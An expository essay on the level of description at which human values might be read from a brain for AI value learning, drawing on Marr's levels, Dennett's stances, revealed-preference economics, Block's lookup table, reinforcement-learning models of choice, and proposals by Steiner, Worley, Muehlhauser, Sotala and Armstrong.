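# The level of description at which values are read from a brain

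## One brain, several descriptions

A level of description is a vocabulary of states and laws for describing a system, coarser or finer than other vocabularies for the same system. A biochemist can describe a brain as molecules and membranes, a physiologist as networks of firing cells, a psychologist as memories and the steps that work on them, and a friend as a person with desires. Scientists can usually pick the level that suits their questions without deciding which one is right. Reading a person's values off the brain requires that decision, because the values might show up in one vocabulary and look different in another, or be missing from it.

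People who want to read values from a brain are mostly thinking about advanced AI, which will need some account of what humans want it to pursue. People's statements and choices are both imperfect guides to what they want, because people flatter themselves when they talk, and their choices also reflect slips, habit and ignorance. A complete model of the brain would contain whatever produces both, so some proposals are to find the decision procedure that the brain runs and take the person's values from that. June Ku's proposal, for example, leaves the choice of level to a formal search.

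### Cake or fruit

A diner at a lunch counter looks at a slice of cake and a bowl of fruit, and takes the cake.

At the *biophysical level*, this is an event among ions, membranes, synapses and molecules. Sodium ions rush into a nerve cell through channels in its membrane, the voltage across the membrane jumps, and the jump travels down a fibre and releases molecules that act on the next cell. A description that followed this process through enough cells would eventually reach the hand closing on a plate, without ever using the words "cake" or "want".

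The *neural-circuit level* deals in populations of neurons, their firing and their connections. The cells of most interest here are those that respond to reward, and Lloyd and Dayan (2015), in *Tamping Ramping*, set out the standard model of them. The value *V*(*s*) of a state *s* is the total reward that the animal can expect from there on, with later rewards counting for less. When the animal moves from *s* to a new state *s′* and receives a reward *r* on the way, the model compares what came with what the animal expected:

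δ = *r* + γ*V*(*s′*) − *V*(*s*)

The factor γ, between 0 and 1, discounts the future. Short bursts of activity in the dopamine cells of the midbrain resemble δ. They follow an unexpected reward, but once the animal has learned that a cue predicts the reward, they follow the cue instead. Our diner has eaten a lot of cake, so on this model her burst comes when she sees the slice. A *policy*, a rule that assigns actions to states, can then improve by favouring actions that lead to states of higher value.

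The *cognitive level* describes mental representations and the procedures that operate on them. The diner remembers their last slice of this cake, remembers an orange that turned out sour, compares the two memories and picks the better option. This account could be correct whatever kind of cells stored the memories.

At the *intentional level*, the subject is the whole person, with beliefs, desires and reasons. She believes the cake is fresh, and she wants it but wishes she did not.

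All four descriptions can be true of the same few seconds, but someone looking for her values would learn different things from each. The biophysical description reveals nothing about her values without a way to translate physical states into them. The circuit description suggests that she valued the cake more, provided that the activity really represents worth to her. The cognitive description also points to cake, but it shows that one sour orange influenced the result. The intentional description includes two conflicting attitudes, and her taking the cake shows only which one she acted on at lunch.

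### Marr's three levels

The best-known scheme of levels in brain science comes from David Marr, who studied vision at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. He illustrated it with a supermarket cash register.

Marr's *computational* level covers what the device does and why. The cash register adds rather than multiplies because of what shoppers and shopkeepers expect of a bill: buying nothing should cost nothing, the order of the goods should not affect the total, paying for two piles separately should cost the same as paying for them together, and returning an item should cancel its price. Addition is the operation that satisfies these rules. The *algorithmic* level covers how the device represents numbers and the procedure it uses to work on them. With Arabic numerals, the register can add the rightmost digits first and carry. *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks*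 (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) mentions binary and Roman numerals as alternatives, and the procedure would change with the notation. The *implementational* level covers how the device physically carries out the algorithm. *Marr's Three Levels* (McClamrock, 1991) contrasts digits stored as positions of a ten-notch metal wheel with digits stored as electrical states of a circuit, though a child with a pencil may follow the same algorithm as either machine.

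The list of levels took some time to settle. Poggio (2012), in *The Levels of Understanding framework, revised*, recalls that it began in work with Werner Reichardt on the visual system of the fly, where the levels were cells and circuits, algorithms, and the behaviour of the organism. Marr insisted on replacing behaviour with computation. Marr (1976), in *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology*, then listed four levels, separating mechanisms such as adders and memories from the transistors or neurons that make them up. Marr and Poggio, in *From Understanding Computation to Understanding Neural Circuitry*, called the four "nearly independent". The model was thermodynamics, in which physicists describe heat in its own terms rather than with a wave equation for every particle, and try to show that the two descriptions are consistent in principle.

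By 2012 Poggio wanted to add learning and evolution as higher levels, though he conceded that any complete list would be arbitrary. A colleague, Keith Nishihara, replied that learning has its own computational theory, algorithms and mechanisms. This seems right, and it suggests that Marr's levels are questions one can ask about anything that processes information. They need not be layers of a system with cells at the bottom.

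### Dennett's three stances

In *True Believers*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981) describes three strategies for predicting what a thing will do, which he calls stances. An observer who takes the *physical stance* works out what the thing consists of and what acts on it, then applies the laws of physics. In principle this always works, but it is often impractical. An observer who takes the *design stance* ignores the physical details, assumes that the thing has a certain design, and predicts that it will behave as designed. Almost anyone can tell when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. But the design stance only covers designed behaviour, so predicting what the clock does when pumped full of liquid helium requires physics.

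An observer who takes the *intentional stance* treats a thing as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe given its situation and what it ought to desire, and predicts that it will act to further those desires in light of those beliefs. Under Dennett's rules, the default beliefs are the truths that bear on the agent's interests and that its experience has made available. The default desires are survival, food, comfort, absence of pain and a few others, plus whatever the agent believes to be good for it or the best means to its other ends. Attributing a desire that is detrimental to the agent requires a special explanation.

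Food and comfort are on the default list, so it isn't odd that the diner wants cake. But if she believes the cake is bad for her, the rules also give a reason to expect her to take the fruit, and the observer needs one of these stories, about temptation, to predict that she will take the cake. An intentional description therefore already includes some judgement about what a person in her position ought to want.

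### Why the two schemes do not line up

The two lists do not quite match entry for entry, although both have three and run from the physical to the abstract.

McClamrock argues that Marr's scheme wrongly combines two different kinds of change. A change of *grain* breaks a component into smaller components. A change of *context* redescribes the same component by its role in a larger system. For example, the air valve in a carburettor is a choke if it sits above the fuel jets and a throttle if it sits below them, though its size is the same in both positions. One can also describe what a computer does at several grains, such as the machine instructions or the Lisp program that they carry out. McClamrock proposes letting research decide how many levels of organisation a system has, and asking three questions at each: what the structure is, what its parts contribute to the whole, and what implements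 its basic operations. On this view a brain might have one algorithmic level, many nested ones, or none, so there may be no single algorithm to read off.

Biophysics and circuits, by contrast, differ in scale, since circuits are made of cells, which are made of membranes and molecules. Marr's questions do not separate the two, and all of them can be asked about a single circuit. Lloyd and Dayan discuss a slow rise in dopamine as rats approach a reward, which is puzzling because the standard model implies that a predictable rise should disappear with learning. They consider three explanations, described in their subtitle as "algorithmic, implementational, and computational", and all three concern the signal at the same scale. The rise may reflect the resolution of uncertainty about when the animal will act, dopamine may directly influence the mechanism of choice, or the signal may relate to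 how vigorously to act.

The intentional level also differs from Marr's computational level. We can explain what a cash register computes, and why, without attributing beliefs or desires to it. The same is true of parts of people. Marr analysed how vision gets depth from disparities, the small differences between the images in the two eyes. His theory assumes that each item in an image has at most one disparity value and that disparity varies smoothly almost everywhere. This is a computational theory of something in the diner's brain, but she has no beliefs or desires about disparity.

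The intentional stance can also work for systems with no plausible underlying algorithm. *Contextual emergence of intentionality* (beim Graben, 2018) discusses nickel microspheres that float on water in an alternating magnetic field. They assemble into snake-like swimmers that wander about and pick up loose spheres, and people who watch them find it hard not to speak of hunger and hunting. Mechanics, electromagnetism and hydrodynamics explain all of this behavior.

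The intentional level most closely resembles the *knowledge level*. In *The Knowledge Level*, the computer scientist Allen Newell (1980) placed this level directly above the level of programs and symbols. An agent at the knowledge level has a body, goals and knowledge. Its one law is that if it knows an action will lead to one of its goals, it selects that action. The program level below describes how the agent encodes its knowledge.

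Newell thought that Dennett was describing the same class of systems but was wrong to make the levels depend on the observer. He argued that one cannot abstract a logic circuit from just any piece of electronics, so having a logic level is a fact about the electronics. He repeated the point in a reply in the AIList Digest (1988), an electronic newsletter, where he said that nobody describes an engineer who considers a circuit as taking an "electronic-circuits stance". The disagreement may be smaller than this suggests, since Dennett also calls belief a perfectly objective phenomenon, though one that only a user of the intentional strategy can discern.

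| Level | Vocabulary | Nearest in Marr | Nearest in Dennett |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biophysical | ions, membranes, synapses, molecules | implementational | physical stance |
| Neural-circuit | populations of neurons, firing, connections | implementational, partly algorithmic | physical or design stance |
| Cognitive | representations and procedures | algorithmic | design stance |
| Intentional | beliefs, desires, reasons | none (computational is closest) | intentional stance |

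### States, arrows and numbers

A *coarse-graining* maps a finer level of description to a coarser one by grouping many fine-grained states into one coarser state. In beim Graben's example of a gas, the fine description lists the position and momentum of every particle, while the coarse one lists only pressure, volume and temperature, which are related by a law of their own. In the same way, patterns of activity across many neurons can serve as single cognitive representations.

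A toy brain shows what a good grouping requires. It has six states, and each arrow leads to the state that comes next:

1 → 3 → 5 → 5 …

2 → 4 → 6 → 6 …

In states 1 and 2 both dishes are in view, in 3 and 4 the arm is moving towards the cake, and in 5 and 6 the hand holds it. Within each pair, the only difference is that a certain ion channel is open in the odd state. Grouping the states as A = {1, 2}, B = {3, 4} and C = {5, 6} gives a coarser description. Whichever state in A the brain starts from, it goes to B and then to C, so the coarse description has its own transitions, A → B → C, and they match those of the detailed description.

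Most groupings do worse. With {1, 4}, {2, 3} and {5, 6}, state 1 leads into the second group and state 4 into the third, so knowing that the brain is in the first group does not tell one where it goes next. Another grouping passes the test but is useless. If {1, 3, 5} is one coarse state and {2, 4, 6} another, odd always leads to odd and even to even, but the result is a lawful description of an ion channel, which makes no choices. Staying in step therefore rules out some coarse-grainings but does not identify the one that concerns the choice.

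Real systems will match a computational description only approximately. In McClamrock's example, a device that makes overflow errors only on astronomically large numbers is still an adder, but one that makes them on anything above 7 probably is not. McClamrock doubts that there is a general rule for how close the match must be.

A *decision algorithm* is a formal procedure with states for beliefs and preferences and a rule that turns those states and any inputs into choices. The diner's algorithm might contain the belief that both dishes are on the counter, a ranking of cake above fruit, and the rule "take the highest-ranked dish that you believe is there". The six-state brain is too small for us to tell whether it runs this algorithm, because its arrows cover only one situation. To justify the label "prefers cake", we would also have to know what happens when the cake has sold out, or when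 it is hidden and she wrongly believes it has sold out.

A *utility function* assigns numbers to outcomes so that preferred outcomes get higher numbers. If a diner prefers cake to fruit and fruit to nothing, it might assign them 2, 1 and 0. When the outcomes are certain, only the order matters, so 10, 3 and 0 would produce the same choices. Under risk, the sizes matter too. Suppose she can have either fruit for sure or a coin toss between cake and nothing. The usual rule multiplies each outcome's number by its probability and adds the results. With the first set of numbers, the toss is worth ½ × 2 + ½ × 0 = 1, the same as the fruit. With the second set, the toss is worth 5 and the fruit 3, so she should toss. A method that recovers only her ranking therefore leaves out information that anyone choosing for her under uncertainty would need.

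Such numbers are also ambiguous, since they may stand for something in her head or merely summarise what she chooses. Newell was suspicious of using them as a summary. He observed that a formal system can determine every choice if we credit the agent with a complete set of preferences over all situations, but the choices then no longer follow from the agent's goals and its knowledge of the task.

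Anyone trying to read the diner's values from her brain therefore has to ask whether the level of description changes the result. If her circuits, her cognitive procedures, and her beliefs and desires all lead to the same utility function, one can use whichever level is easiest to measure. If they lead to different utility functions, one needs further grounds for choosing a level. Those grounds might be how well and how simply each description predicts her behavior, the causal structure of her brain, or her own standards for which of her wants should count.

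## The view that values belong to the description of the whole person

On one view, the diner's values are at the intentional level and not below it. "She prefers cake to fruit" then describes a regularity in a useful model of her, just as the ideal gas law describes how pressure, volume and temperature are related in a model of a gas. No single molecule has a temperature, and a physicist who searched the gas for the part that is its temperature would have misunderstood the word. Someone who searches the diner's brain for the part that is her liking for cake may be making the same mistake.

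The main attraction of this view is that an intentional description can explain a lot of behaviour with little information. In *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, Dietrich and List (2016) compare two ways of explaining why a cat turns up in the kitchen while its owner is preparing food. One traces signals from the cat's senses through its nervous system to its muscles, which nobody can do in practice. The other says that the cat wants to eat and believes there is food in the kitchen. If the owner lets the cat smell food in the living room instead, the second explanation needs only one changed belief, whereas the first requires tracing the signals all over again. Dietrich and List accept that physical facts settle everything the cat does. They deny that the best explanation must therefore be a physical one, because most of the physical detail makes no difference to where the cat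 goes.

The view also fits the way people talk. Two people can want the same thing even though their brains differ in many ways, and the physical states that go with wanting it may share nothing that a physiologist would recognise.

### Competent preferences

Charlie Steiner, who writes about how an AI could learn human values, has turned the view into a rough method. Steiner calls a preference *competent* if it is very useful to model the person as an agent who has it. For example, someone competently prefers two bananas to one if this model reliably predicts their actions across many situations, especially those they are likely to meet. Even if they say they prefer two, the preference is incompetent if their answer changes with the wording of the question or the order in which they read the arguments, and assuming the preference doesn't help explain their other preferences.

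One way to score a model is to subtract its length from its usefulness over some period:

competence = bits of predictive usefulness − bits of model complexity

Suppose someone is offered a choice of one banana or two a hundred times, and takes two on ninety occasions. Without any knowledge of what the person wants, a predictor has to treat each choice as a coin toss, so recording the choices takes a hundred bits. A model that expects two bananas nine times in ten allows short codes for the expected choice and long ones for the exceptions, which reduces the total to about 47 bits and saves 53. If the model takes 20 bits to write down, its score is 33. Over ten offers it would save only about 5 bits, which is less than the 20 needed to write it down.

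On this view, a person can have a preference that has never been satisfied. Someone who has only ever received one banana at a time can competently prefer two, if wanting two helps to explain how they have reacted to receiving one.

A model that contains only neurons might predict a person well, so the score alone gives no reason to include preferences. Steiner therefore allows only "agent-shaped" models, which describe the person as pursuing something. These models also need some human limitations. Some sequence of movements that Steiner could physically make would presumably lead to a cure for cancer, and an agent of unlimited ability who failed to make them would seem to want cancer to continue. Steiner leaves it to common sense which actions are really available, and admits that the definition of "agent-shaped" is "somewhat magical", meaning that the step ought to be possible but nobody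 knows how to do it.

This gap matters for the choice of level because the score only ranks the models that Steiner admits. Steiner's rule for admitting models, not the score, put values at the intentional level. Someone who thought values were neural signals could admit only models that contain such signals, and calculate the score in the same way.

Steiner also acknowledges that how well a preference predicts behavior can differ from how much it matters to the person. People can care deeply about a value they are still vague about, while being perfectly consistent about trifles. The diner's liking for cake might predict a hundred lunches, and her wish to be a good sister only an occasional, erratic phone call. Steiner argues that this difference has a limit, because a preference that is almost useless for predicting someone can hardly be very important to them. That seems right in most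 cases, but it is less convincing for wishes about situations that rarely arise, such as how the diner would want her family to treat her if she lost her memory.

The method also does not produce a single list of values. "I like dancing" belongs to a model that divides the day into activities such as dancing or taking the bus, while "I like tasting sugar" belongs to a model made of brief sensations. Both models may score well, and Steiner does not think either is the true one. A person who gave up dancing to stay at home and eat sugar would be doing well according to the second model but badly according to the first. Each model, like the gas law, works within limits, and human preferences about something as large as a galaxy may fall outside the limits of every model.

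### The exchange over valence

Gordon Worley thinks that this approach starts too late in the causal chain. In *Deconfusing Human Values Research Agenda v1* (2020), Worley loosely defines values as "stuff people care about" and argues that theories of preference locate them at the wrong level of abstraction. A general preference for cake over cookies covers tomorrow as well as today, but general preferences can be circular. A preference for cake over cookies at this moment avoids that problem, but is little help in predicting what the person would want in a new situation. Behaviour also doesn't reveal *latent* preferences, which nothing has yet activated.

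Worley therefore treats values as the inputs that determine the output of a person's decision-making process. Preferences are statistical regularities in the resulting actions, so they come causally after decisions, except that people can notice their own preferences and let them influence what they do next. Worley's best guess is that the inputs are *valence*, the brain's marking of things as good or bad, and that valence has to do with minimising errors in the brain's predictions. Finding out what someone values would then be a problem for neuroscience.

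One commenter on the agenda replied that Worley had changed levels of description partway through the argument. According to the commenter, physics has events but no acts, because acting involves the possibility of having done something else, which is an idea about agents. Physics does not single out a decision process either; an observer finds one only by adopting a description that includes decisions. Preferences belong to a level above that process, so they come neither before nor after the decisions, just as the pressure of a gas comes neither before nor after the collisions of its molecules. The commenter agreed that the brain plausibly computes a single currency for rating most decisions, but did not agree that this currency is what people mean when they talk about their values, tastes or intentions.

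Worley conceded that the point about before and after was probably correct, and made a weaker claim instead, that what happens at the higher level is meaningful but not sufficient, so values are *also* a neuroscience problem. The commenter does seem to have removed the main reason for equating values with valence. A cause of a choice isn't necessarily a value, since the diner's blood sugar also affects her choice of lunch. But it doesn't follow that anyone can find out what she values without looking at her brain.

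Another commenter doubted that modelling the process that generates a thing is easier than modelling the thing itself, since humans are much easier to model than evolution. Worley agreed that modelling the process is harder, but thought it might be necessary anyway. If latent preferences do not show in behaviour, the evidence for them may be in the mechanisms that will later produce them.

### Choices without psychology

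Economists have long defended a more minimal version of the view, in which a model of a person need only get the person's choices right. Milton Friedman argued that a theory should be judged by whether its predictions are accurate enough, even if its assumptions look unrealistic. One of his examples was an expert billiard player, who makes shots as if he knew the formulas for the paths of the balls and could do the calculations instantly. If asked how he does it, the player may say that he just figures it out. The formulas still predict his shots, because he would not be an expert if he could not get much the same results. Friedman thought firms likewise behave as if they were calculating how to maximise their expected returns.

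An "as if" model can predict well even when it attributes a desire to something that has none. In another of Friedman's examples, the leaves on a tree grow as if each one were trying to get as much sunlight as it could, given the leaves around it. This correctly predicts that leaves will usually be denser on the south side, but leaves do not want anything. Friedman preferred the explanation that leaves grow better in the sun, because it belongs to a theory that covers many other phenomena.

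Gul and Pesendorfer, two Princeton economists, took the position furthest in *The Case for Mindless Economics* (2005), which opposed the growing use of psychology and brain data in economics. Dietrich and List find three claims in the essay: economists should test their theories only against evidence about choices; two theories that imply the same choices have the same content; and a theory should represent choices, ideally with people maximising some function. The blogger Noahpinion noted in *"The Case For Mindless Economics", 10 years on* (2015) that psychology may still give economists ideas.

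The preferences in such a theory are *revealed preferences*, which economists define by what someone chooses, without claiming anything about what goes on inside the person. If the diner takes cake whenever there is cake, and fruit when the only alternative is soup, then the ranking cake, fruit, soup summarises her choices. A brain scan could not refute this ranking, because it makes no claim about her brain. An early response on Econlib (2006) accepted the general principle, remarking that no study of the common cat could disprove a theorem about prime numbers, but objected that the essay pushed it too far. Schipper, in *How mindless is standard economics really?*, argues that standard economics itself already uses evidence other than choices, because it has content that no general choice procedure can reveal.

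Brain scans cannot contradict a summary of the diner's choices, but that summary can leave out something important about her values. She took the cake while wishing that she did not want it. A summary of her lunches includes the cake but not the wish, unless the wish affects some other choice, such as paying the café to hide the dessert. Gul and Pesendorfer can accept this omission because they want a science that predicts choices and do not need it to improve anyone's life. However, the summary is a poor basis for deciding what to do on her behalf.

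### The mentalist reply

Dietrich and List defend *mentalism*, the view that preferences and beliefs are real features of people, as real as electrons, which nobody observes directly either. They point out that talk of revealed preference confuses a claim about evidence with a claim about what exists. An economist can hold that choices are the only evidence for preferences without holding that preferences are just choices. Archaeologists work from broken pots, but their theories are about how people lived. New kinds of evidence can also become available. Physicists' theories included the Higgs boson long before any experiment detected it, and economists might one day make good use of verbal reports or brain data.

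Dietrich and List's positive argument starts from the premise that scientists provisionally accept the entities their best theories require, unless they have reason to doubt those theories. The best theories of economic decision-making all contain something that plays the role of preferences and beliefs. So economists who regard their subject as a normal science should accept that preferences and beliefs exist. A follower of Friedman could reply that these theories are only calculating devices. But that economist would then be believing some parts of a successful theory and dismissing others as convenient fictions, and Dietrich and List think physicists do not treat quarks that way.

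In an example from the economist Amartya Sen, a guest at a dinner party can choose a large, a medium or a small apple, and takes the medium one. When the large apple is gone, the guest takes the small one instead of the medium. No ranking of the apples fits both choices, because the first puts medium above small and the second does the opposite. The guest is being polite, and would take the largest apple at home. But the choices at the party would look the same if the guest were seeking approval, or had complicated preferences about combinations of apples and company.

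Dietrich and List observe that the guest would give a different honest answer under each of these explanations, and might also choose differently elsewhere. Anyone acting for the guest needs to know which explanation is correct. An assistant who had seen only the party, and inferred that the guest likes modest-sized apples, would buy the wrong ones for the guest's kitchen.

None of this implies that values should be described at the level of neurons. Dietrich and List think Gul and Pesendorfer's arguments could help support "brainless" economics, which does without neuroscience, but that the pair mistook them for a case for "mindless" economics, which does without mental states. Mentalism therefore rules out the revealed-preference version of the whole-person view, but not a stronger version in which an intentional description is true of something. It does raise a problem for the stronger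 version, though. Dietrich and List favour what the decision theorist Peter Wakker calls *homeomorphic* models, which predict the right choices and also have internal processes that match the person's. Such a model is already partly a description at the cognitive level.

### Block's lookup table

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block imagined a machine that talks like a person but has nothing like a person's internal processing. Its programmers list every conversation that could be typed in an hour and keep those in which one party's replies are sensible. To give the replies a consistent personality, they might imagine what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the second sentence. After the judge's next remark, it looks for conversations that begin with all three sentences,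 and so on until the hour is up. It can respond sensibly to anything the judge types. Block thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster", and concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it.

He extends the idea to behaviour in general. If a robot's senses can deliver only a finite number of different signals, it can receive only a finite number of sequences of them in a given time, so programmers could in principle store a response to each sequence. Such a robot could take cake whenever Aunt Bertha would, and complain in her words when there was only fruit. The description "wants cake" would predict the robot's behaviour as well as it predicts Bertha's, and would be much shorter than the list of stored responses. If Steiner's score applied to robots, this one would competently prefer cake.

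Block roughly estimates that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful twenty-word sentences, and hence 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations of a hundred sentences, more than the number of particles in the universe. Shieber argues that no memorising machine could therefore pass the test (*In Support of Behavioral Tests of Intelligence*, 2015). Block answers that a claim about what intelligence *is* must hold for every possible machine, including those nobody could build. This answer works against a definition of intelligence, but less well against someone who recommends intentional description as a way of reading human values, because humans are not lookup tables, as Block himself insists.

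Dennett suggested repairing the definition by requiring that a system avoid an exponential explosion of search. Block replied that this is already a condition on what happens inside the system, so adding it means conceding his main point. Ben-Yami, in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, disputes the example itself, arguing that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not the nature of its processing, shows that it lacks intelligence.

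Even if the argument succeeds, it does not select a level for values, because it rules out only one kind of processing. Block thinks it would be chauvinism to call Martians unintelligent merely because they produced the same behaviour as humans by different psychological mechanisms. He also attributes the machine's apparent intelligence to its programmers, and by the same reasoning the robot's apparent liking for cake is Bertha's. If the programmers had predicted her correctly, an observer could learn as much about her tastes from watching the robot as from watching her. The intentional description would identify her values correctly but attribute them to the robot.

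An older objection, which Block credits to Roderick Chisholm and Peter Geach, causes more trouble for reading values from behaviour. Someone who wants an ice cream cone will take it only if they recognise it as ice cream and don't mind owing a favour in return. What a desire leads a person to do depends on their other beliefs and desires, so different combinations can produce the same behaviour. One diner might love cake, and another might hate it but want above all else to seem to love it. If the second diner never slipped, both would eat the same lunches and answer every question about those lunches the same way. An observer would have to examine their internal states to find out which of them would be glad if the cake were taken off the menu.

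## The view that values are parts of the cognitive process

A diner who loves cake and one who only wants to seem to love it eat the same lunches, but they compare the dishes differently. In the first diner, the memory of how cake tastes raises the cake's rating. In the second, that memory lowers the rating, but the thought of the people watching raises it by a larger amount. On the cognitive view, values are representations that play this kind of role in someone's thinking, so to identify a person's values, an observer has to know how the person chooses as well as what they choose.

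The procedure matters because the same stored item can mean different things in different procedures. Suppose a diner's memory links the number 9 with cake and 3 with fruit, and she takes whichever dish has the higher number. If each good slice raises the number for cake and each stale one lowers it, the number records how good cake has been. If the number goes up whenever she takes cake, however it tastes, it only counts how often she has taken it. She might choose the same dishes either way, but a count like that is a poor guide to what she values.

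A person's choices can sometimes suggest the opposite of what they value. *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (Sotala, 2016) describes a test in which a child points at one of two trays, one with five treats and one with two, and then receives the tray they did not point at. Three-year-olds often point at the five treats even though they understand the rule. A record of their choices would suggest that they prefer fewer treats.

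Knowing the reasons behind a preference also helps when circumstances change. American law once held that landowners owned everything above their land. When aeroplanes arrived, Congress made the airways public. Sotala suggests that this seemed acceptable because it cost landowners little and made air travel possible. Someone who knew only that landowners preferred unlimited ownership could not have worked out that the change would be acceptable.

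### Three systems that rate options

Human choices break the rules that anyone with a consistent utility function would follow. Luke Muehlhauser (2012), in *The Human's Hidden Utility Function (Maybe)*, suggested this may be because three systems in the brain rate the options separately, and all three influence the choice. He took the three systems from a review by the neuroscientist Peter Dayan.

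The *model-based* system learns how the world works, including which actions lead to which outcomes, and searches through possible plans for the best one. The *model-free* system stores a value for each action, based on how well that action has turned out, and does not represent the outcomes. The *Pavlovian* system makes an animal automatically approach attractive things and withdraw from unpleasant ones, even when this is self-defeating. In one experiment, animals kept approaching food that moved away as they approached and would have come closer if they had retreated.

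Dayan's example of the difference between the first two is an animal that has learned to press a lever for cheese. Suppose the cheese is worth 10, and after each press the model-free system moves its stored value *Q* a tenth of the way towards the reward *r* that the animal received:

*Q* ← *Q* + 0.1 × (*r* − *Q*)

After many presses, *Q* is close to 10. Then someone poisons the cheese, so that eating it is now worth −10, and the animal learns this without pressing the lever. The model-based system can combine the fact that the lever brings cheese with the fact that cheese is now bad, and compute that pressing is worth −10. The model-free system has only its stored value, which is unchanged, so it still favours pressing. If the animal acted on that value and kept eating the cheese, *Q* would fall to about 8 after the first meal and 6.2 after the second, and would become negative only after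 the seventh.

Muehlhauser thought that, on reflection, people might embrace the model-based system's values as their own and reject the output of the other two systems, which evolved because they need less computation. The human utility function would then be "hidden" only because the other two systems interfere with it. Muehlhauser hoped this could help with coherent extrapolated volition, Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should pursue what people would want if they knew more and had thought further. The suggestion was tentative because nobody knew how the three ratings combine or whether the model-based system uses anything like a coherent utility function.

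The cheese example gives the proposal limited support. The animal's two systems differ because one uses an out-of-date rating, not because they value poison differently. More generally, Dayan notes that three systems could share one utility function and still favour different actions. Where this explains the conflict between systems, discarding the out-of-date ratings loses nothing of value.

But the systems might also value different things. Yudkowsky was suspicious of the proposal because it would make the problem so much easier, and he imagined someone jumping up to say, "Ha ha! Love and friendship were actually in the other two!" Several commenters on Muehlhauser's post gave reasons to take this possibility seriously. One asked where the model-based system gets its ultimate goals. A planner can work out that a phone call will please a friend, but it must get the idea that pleasing the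 friend is good from somewhere else. Another commenter thought it came from the Pavlovian system. A third reported that the part of the mind that does arithmetic seemed willing to kill a million people to save a million and ten, and that a simple urge to avoid something horrible seemed to hold it back.

These are only introspective reports and guesses, but they show a gap in the proposal. There are three candidates from the science, and the choice between them depends on what a person would endorse on reflection. If someone would endorse their automatic warmth towards their friends, that is a reason to keep it by Muehlhauser's own test.

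### How the three systems have fared

The distinction between model-based and model-free learning is still used in textbooks and clinics. *Using computational models of learning to advance cognitive behavioral therapy* (2025) presents them as two ways of estimating value, much as Dayan did. *A single reinforcement learning model to unify habit formation and Pavlovian-instrumental interaction* (2026) calls the pair "widely accepted", although it aims to replace the separate systems with one.

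The model-free system is the most in doubt. Collins (2025), in *A habit and working memory model as an alternative account*, reanalysed seven datasets from 594 people learning by trial and error. In the main version of the task, participants saw pictures one at a time and had to learn which of three keys was correct for each. Some blocks had only two pictures, which people can easily hold in mind, and others had up to six, which is harder. Any slow learning from reward should be clearest in the blocks with more pictures.

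Each picture had two wrong keys, so a model-free learner that had pressed one of them several times should have been more likely to try the other. People did this in the small blocks. In four of the five datasets with blocks of six, they seemed to have learned nothing from their past mistakes, and in two datasets their late errors were more often ones they had already made. The best-fitting model combined working memory with the tally from the start of this section, a habit process that strengthened the link between a picture and a key every time the person pressed it, right or wrong.

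The tally alone cannot identify the correct key. But working memory steers people towards correct keys, and as they press those keys more often, the tally comes to favour them too. In Collins's simulations of a simple two-option task, the result looked like learning from reward. A researcher who fitted the usual model to such choices could mistake a habit of picking an option for a high valuation of it.

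Other evidence points the same way. Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning*, had 862 people choose repeatedly among four options whose payoffs drifted. The best standard model, which adjusts a stored value a little after each reward, predicted 60.6 per cent of the choices of people it had not been fitted to, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. Allowing any update rule for the same stored values raised this only to 60.8 per cent. A model that had a richer memory of past rewards and did not calculate new values by adjusting old ones reached 68.3 per cent. In a similar four-option task, *AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning* (2026) found that the latest reward replaced the previous value of the chosen option.

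It would be premature to drop automatic valuation, though. *Automatic value learning results in counterproductive human behavior* (2026) reports that people assign value to features of their actions that have nothing to do with the reward. They did so even after explicit instructions and a lot of practice, and it cost them money. Collins also concedes that value learning may matter more in other experiments. There are also doubts about the "two-step task", which researchers use to separate model-free from model-based learning. *Goal-directed behavior and hippocampal activity predict real-life impact of drinking intentions* (2025) notes that people who misunderstand the task's instructions can look model-free, and that some model-free programs can look model-based.

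The evidence for a split between flexible and automatic processes is better than the evidence for any particular account of the automatic ones. If the automatic part is often just a tally, ignoring it, as Muehlhauser proposes, is safer than Yudkowsky feared. But the proposal also requires a separate model-based system whose values one could extract, and working memory, habit and planning may be too entangled to separate this way.

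### Values as concepts that carry feeling

Sotala looks for values in a person's concepts instead. Sotala suggests that people form concepts that group situations in which they were rewarded, and that these concepts take on a positive or negative feeling, which psychologists call *affect*. The concepts then matter to the person for their own sake, even if the original reward stops. On this definition, human values are mental representations that encode the brain's expectations of reward by carrying affect.

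Part of the evidence is that affect behaves as such expectations should. It depends on the state of the body. Rats normally dislike very salty water, but start to like it when they are short of salt. Affect also spreads backwards from an event to whatever leads up to it. A person with a fear of snakes may turn down a trip to the zoo, then become anxious about situations in which someone might suggest the zoo, and then about whatever leads to those situations.

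This definition gives Yudkowsky a more reassuring answer than Muehlhauser could. People attach a lot of good feeling to the concept of friendship, so friendship counts as a value whichever learning system attached the feeling. But the definition seems too broad. The person who fears snakes has bad feelings about invitations, yet few people would say that this person values not being invited. Intuitively, the fear of snakes has contaminated the concept of an invitation, but we cannot distinguish contamination from value by affect alone.

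Sotala admits other gaps. "Wanting" and "liking" seem to be partly separate in the brain, so people can crave what they do not enjoy, and the definition focuses on liking because Sotala has an intuition that it matters more. The framework does not fully explain why people act against their own higher-order desires. It also does not guarantee a consistent ranking, though Sotala thinks a machine could model how someone reasons when two intuitions clash and so predict how they would resolve the conflict.

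### Partial preferences

Stuart Armstrong, who works on how an AI could learn what humans want, treats the comparison of two outcomes as the basic unit of human values. People make these comparisons using a small mental model that includes only a few things. A *partial preference* is a preference within such a model, like "I wish I were rich rather than poor".

Armstrong (2019), in *Partial preferences and models*, uses the example of deciding whether to walk or run home. The *foreground* variables, *Y*, might be how tired the person is and whether a friend is waiting. The *background* variables, *Z*, include the GDP of Sweden and the distance of the Voyager 2 probe from Earth. A foreground and a background together make up a whole world, written *y* + *z*. Someone has a partial preference for *y*⁺ over *y*⁻ if they judge that

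for every *z* in *Z*, *y*⁺ + *z* is a better world than *y*⁻ + *z*

The background conditions have to stay within their usual range, because Voyager 2 would affect how fast the person ran if it were about to hit them.

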